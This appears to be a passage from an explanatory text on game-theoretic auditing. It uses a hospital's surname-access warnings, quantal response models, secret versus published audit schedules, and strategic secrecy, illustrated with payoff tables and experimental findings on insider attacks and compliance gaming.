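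### Making warnings rarer or stricter

In *Learning to Signal in the Goldilocks Zone*, Cooney, Wang and colleagues tried to make players take warnings more seriously. They first used a model of players' responses to adjust the share of false warnings, but the resulting scheme warned more often and the defender did worse. They then showed fewer warnings and kept the share of false ones the same. Some monitored computers now showed no warning, so players could no longer assume that a computer without one was safe.

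Cooney and colleagues prove that sending fewer warnings hurts the defender if attackers are perfectly rational, but it helped against human players. Cutting warnings by a quarter on every computer made players withdraw more often and improved the defender's payoff, and setting the frequency separately for each computer worked even better. They chose those frequencies with machine-learning models trained on 17,786 decisions that players had made after a warning. The models predicted individual decisions only about as accurately as always guessing "attack", but they were good enough for choosing better frequencies.

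The table applies the idea to the hospital's surname alerts, leaving out usability costs. The last row shows another option, keeping all the audits on warned accesses but warning less often, so that each warned access is more likely to be audited.

| Policy | Share warned | Audit chance after a warning | Hospital's payoff if all warned employees withdraw | Payoff if three quarters continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
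| No warnings | 0 | none | −350 | −350 |
| Original warnings | 60% | 1 in 6 | −160 | −303 |
| A quarter fewer warnings | 45% | 1 in 6 | −208 | −314 |
| Stricter warnings | 40% | 1 in 4 | −240 | −323 |

The hospital gains from rarer or stricter warnings only if they change how employees respond. If three quarters of employees ignore the original warnings, sending a quarter fewer helps only if less than two thirds ignore the rarer ones. Stricter warnings help only if less than about 57 per cent ignore them. That seems achievable, because an employee who receives a stricter warning expects to lose 200 by continuing, whereas the original warning left them indifferent, but a hospital would have to test it.

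Warning less often also reduces what an employee gains by retrying until no warning appears. With a quarter fewer warnings, the hospital audits about one in 22 unwarned accesses, so the employee expects to gain 291 from such an access instead of a guaranteed 400.

Cranford, Aggarwal and colleagues adjusted the warnings to each player's history in *Adaptive Cyber Deception*. When the memory model predicted that a player had stopped believing the warnings, the program could switch to a block of turns with only true ones, so that the player lost points by ignoring them. This made players withdraw more often than the original warnings did, though less often than the model had predicted. A hospital could do the same for an employee who keeps ignoring warnings, but few employees would snoop often enough to provide the data needed.

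### Planning for noisy choices

Game theorists had a model of imperfect choice long before these experiments. In the quantal response model, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, people choose better options more often but not always. If option *i* is worth *u*ᵢ, the probability of choosing it is

exp(λ*u*ᵢ) / (sum of exp(λ*u*ⱼ) over all options *j*).

The number λ measures how carefully people choose. At λ = 0 they choose completely at random, and as λ grows they come closer to always picking the best option. At λ = 1, someone is about 2.7 times as likely to choose one option as another worth 1 less.

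In the three-record example, the best schedule against a rational employee makes A and B equally attractive and assumes that the employee opens A. An employee with λ = 1 opens each of them 44 per cent of the time and the neighbour's record, C, 12 per cent of the time. Since a violation on B does the hospital much more harm, it has to move more audits there:

| Audit probabilities (A, B, C) | Hospital's payoff, rational employee | Hospital's payoff, λ = 1 |
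|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.167, 0 | −9.0 | −15.7 |
| 0.323, 0.177, 0 | −9.1 | −14.4 |
| 0.235, 0.265, 0 | −9.9 | −10.0 |

Moving one hundredth of an audit was enough to break the tie for a rational employee, but it barely helps with a noisy one. If the hospital moves about a tenth, the noisy employee chooses A 94 per cent of the time. This adjustment leaves the hospital 0.9 worse off if the employee is rational and 5.7 better off if not, so a hospital that doesn't know λ would do well to make it.

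Quantal response can't explain the insider-attack game. After a warning, attacking and withdrawing were both worth zero, so the model predicts that half the players attack whatever the value of λ, but nearly three quarters did. *Simulations in Cyber-Security* describes work that predicts opponents better by using prospect theory, which allows for the way people weigh losses and distort probabilities. The memory model adds what people have learned from earlier turns. Each addition means more parameters to estimate, and a hospital may confirm only a few dozen violations a year from which to estimate them.

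### Publishing the odds but not the draw

Attackers also differ in what they know. A published audit rate deters violations only while the choice of which accesses to audit stays secret. If the hospital in the one-employee game audits one access in five and the employee can see which one, the employee violates on the other four, and the hospital's payoff is −8.2 instead of −0.2.

*A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that must report on its own conduct every six months, as large online platforms do under EU law. An auditor checks some of the reports, and the firm overstates its results only in periods when it expects no audit.

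The auditor never caught a firm that knew which audit dates had been randomly drawn. A firm that knew only how the dates would be drawn had to guess them, and the auditor caught it in every run, almost as quickly as a firm that overstated every report. With four audits in twelve periods, a firm that reports honestly in four periods of its own choosing has a 1 in 495 chance of covering all the audits.

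The auditor's other safeguards also failed if the firm knew the audit dates. Under one policy, the auditor checked every period after finding a suspicious gap, but the firm avoided triggering this by reporting honestly on the published dates. Keeping the dates secret doesn't stop a firm from basing its report on a smaller sample, which can widen the margin of error so much that the same overstatement passes even if the auditor checks every period. A minimum sample size prevents this, but it also flags firms that have small samples for honest reasons.

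The benchmark gives the firm no payoffs, so it can't show whether a secret draw would deter cheating. Burnat and Davidson tested only a few fixed ways of cheating, and their numbers aren't estimates of how real platforms behave.

### Attackers who have seen only a few audits

If the hospital doesn't publish its audit rate, employees have to infer it from what they see. Suppose an employee knows what happened to 10 past accesses and violates if fewer than 20 per cent of them led to an audit. If the true rate is 20 per cent, the employee sees no audits or only one 38 per cent of the time, so more than a third of employees violate. The hospital needs to audit more often than the threshold rate:

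| What the employee has seen | Hospital's payoff at a 20% audit rate | Best audit rate | Payoff at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The published rate | −0.2 | 20% | −0.2 |
| 100 past accesses | −4.3 | about 33% | −0.34 |
| 10 past accesses | −3.6 | about 52% | −0.58 |

The threshold rate does badly even with 100 observations, because nearly half of employees still see fewer audits than average. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (2019) finds the same weakness in random security games. The standard commitment usually lies on the boundary between two of the attacker's responses, so a small error in the attacker's estimate can change the response. Commitments slightly inside the boundary come close to the ideal payoff and are just as easy to compute.

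If staff believe the published rate, the hospital can avoid those extra audits. A hospital that doesn't want to publish a rate could make its audits more visible, for example by telling staff each time it checks one of their accesses.

### Keeping the audit budget secret

Some auditors do better by keeping information secret than by publicly committing to a strategy. In *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* (2017), Qingyu Guo, Bo An and colleagues model a defender who can disguise some resources, and show that secrecy and public commitment have different advantages, depending on the payoffs.

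A version of the one-employee game shows how secrecy can help. Suppose half of all hospitals can audit 30 per cent of accesses, the other half can audit only 10 per cent, and employees don't know which kind they work for. They expect an audit rate of 20 per cent, which is just enough to deter them. Secrecy helps the hospitals with the lower rate, because their employees would commit violations if they knew it.

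If two thirds of hospitals are short-staffed, the expected rate is about 17 per cent and staff commit violations at every hospital. A well-staffed hospital then gains by publishing its rate. Once all the well-staffed hospitals do so, secrecy stops working because staff can conclude that any hospital that publishes nothing is short-staffed.

The second insider-attack experiment also tested secrecy by showing the monitoring probabilities to only half of its 396 players. Players who saw them attacked slightly more often. The others tended to choose computers with high rewards and low penalties, which the analysts monitored most, so they saw more warnings and withdrew more often. This difference appeared only among players who started without points, and only in the first three rounds.

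In the hospital, an employee who doesn't know the schedule might similarly go for the celebrity's record, which the hospital audits most. But in the experiment, the analysts never had enough capacity to make the attacks unprofitable, so players could use the published probabilities to pick the most profitable attacks and had no reason to stop. An auditor with enough staff to deter every violation would gain much more from publishing its audit rates.
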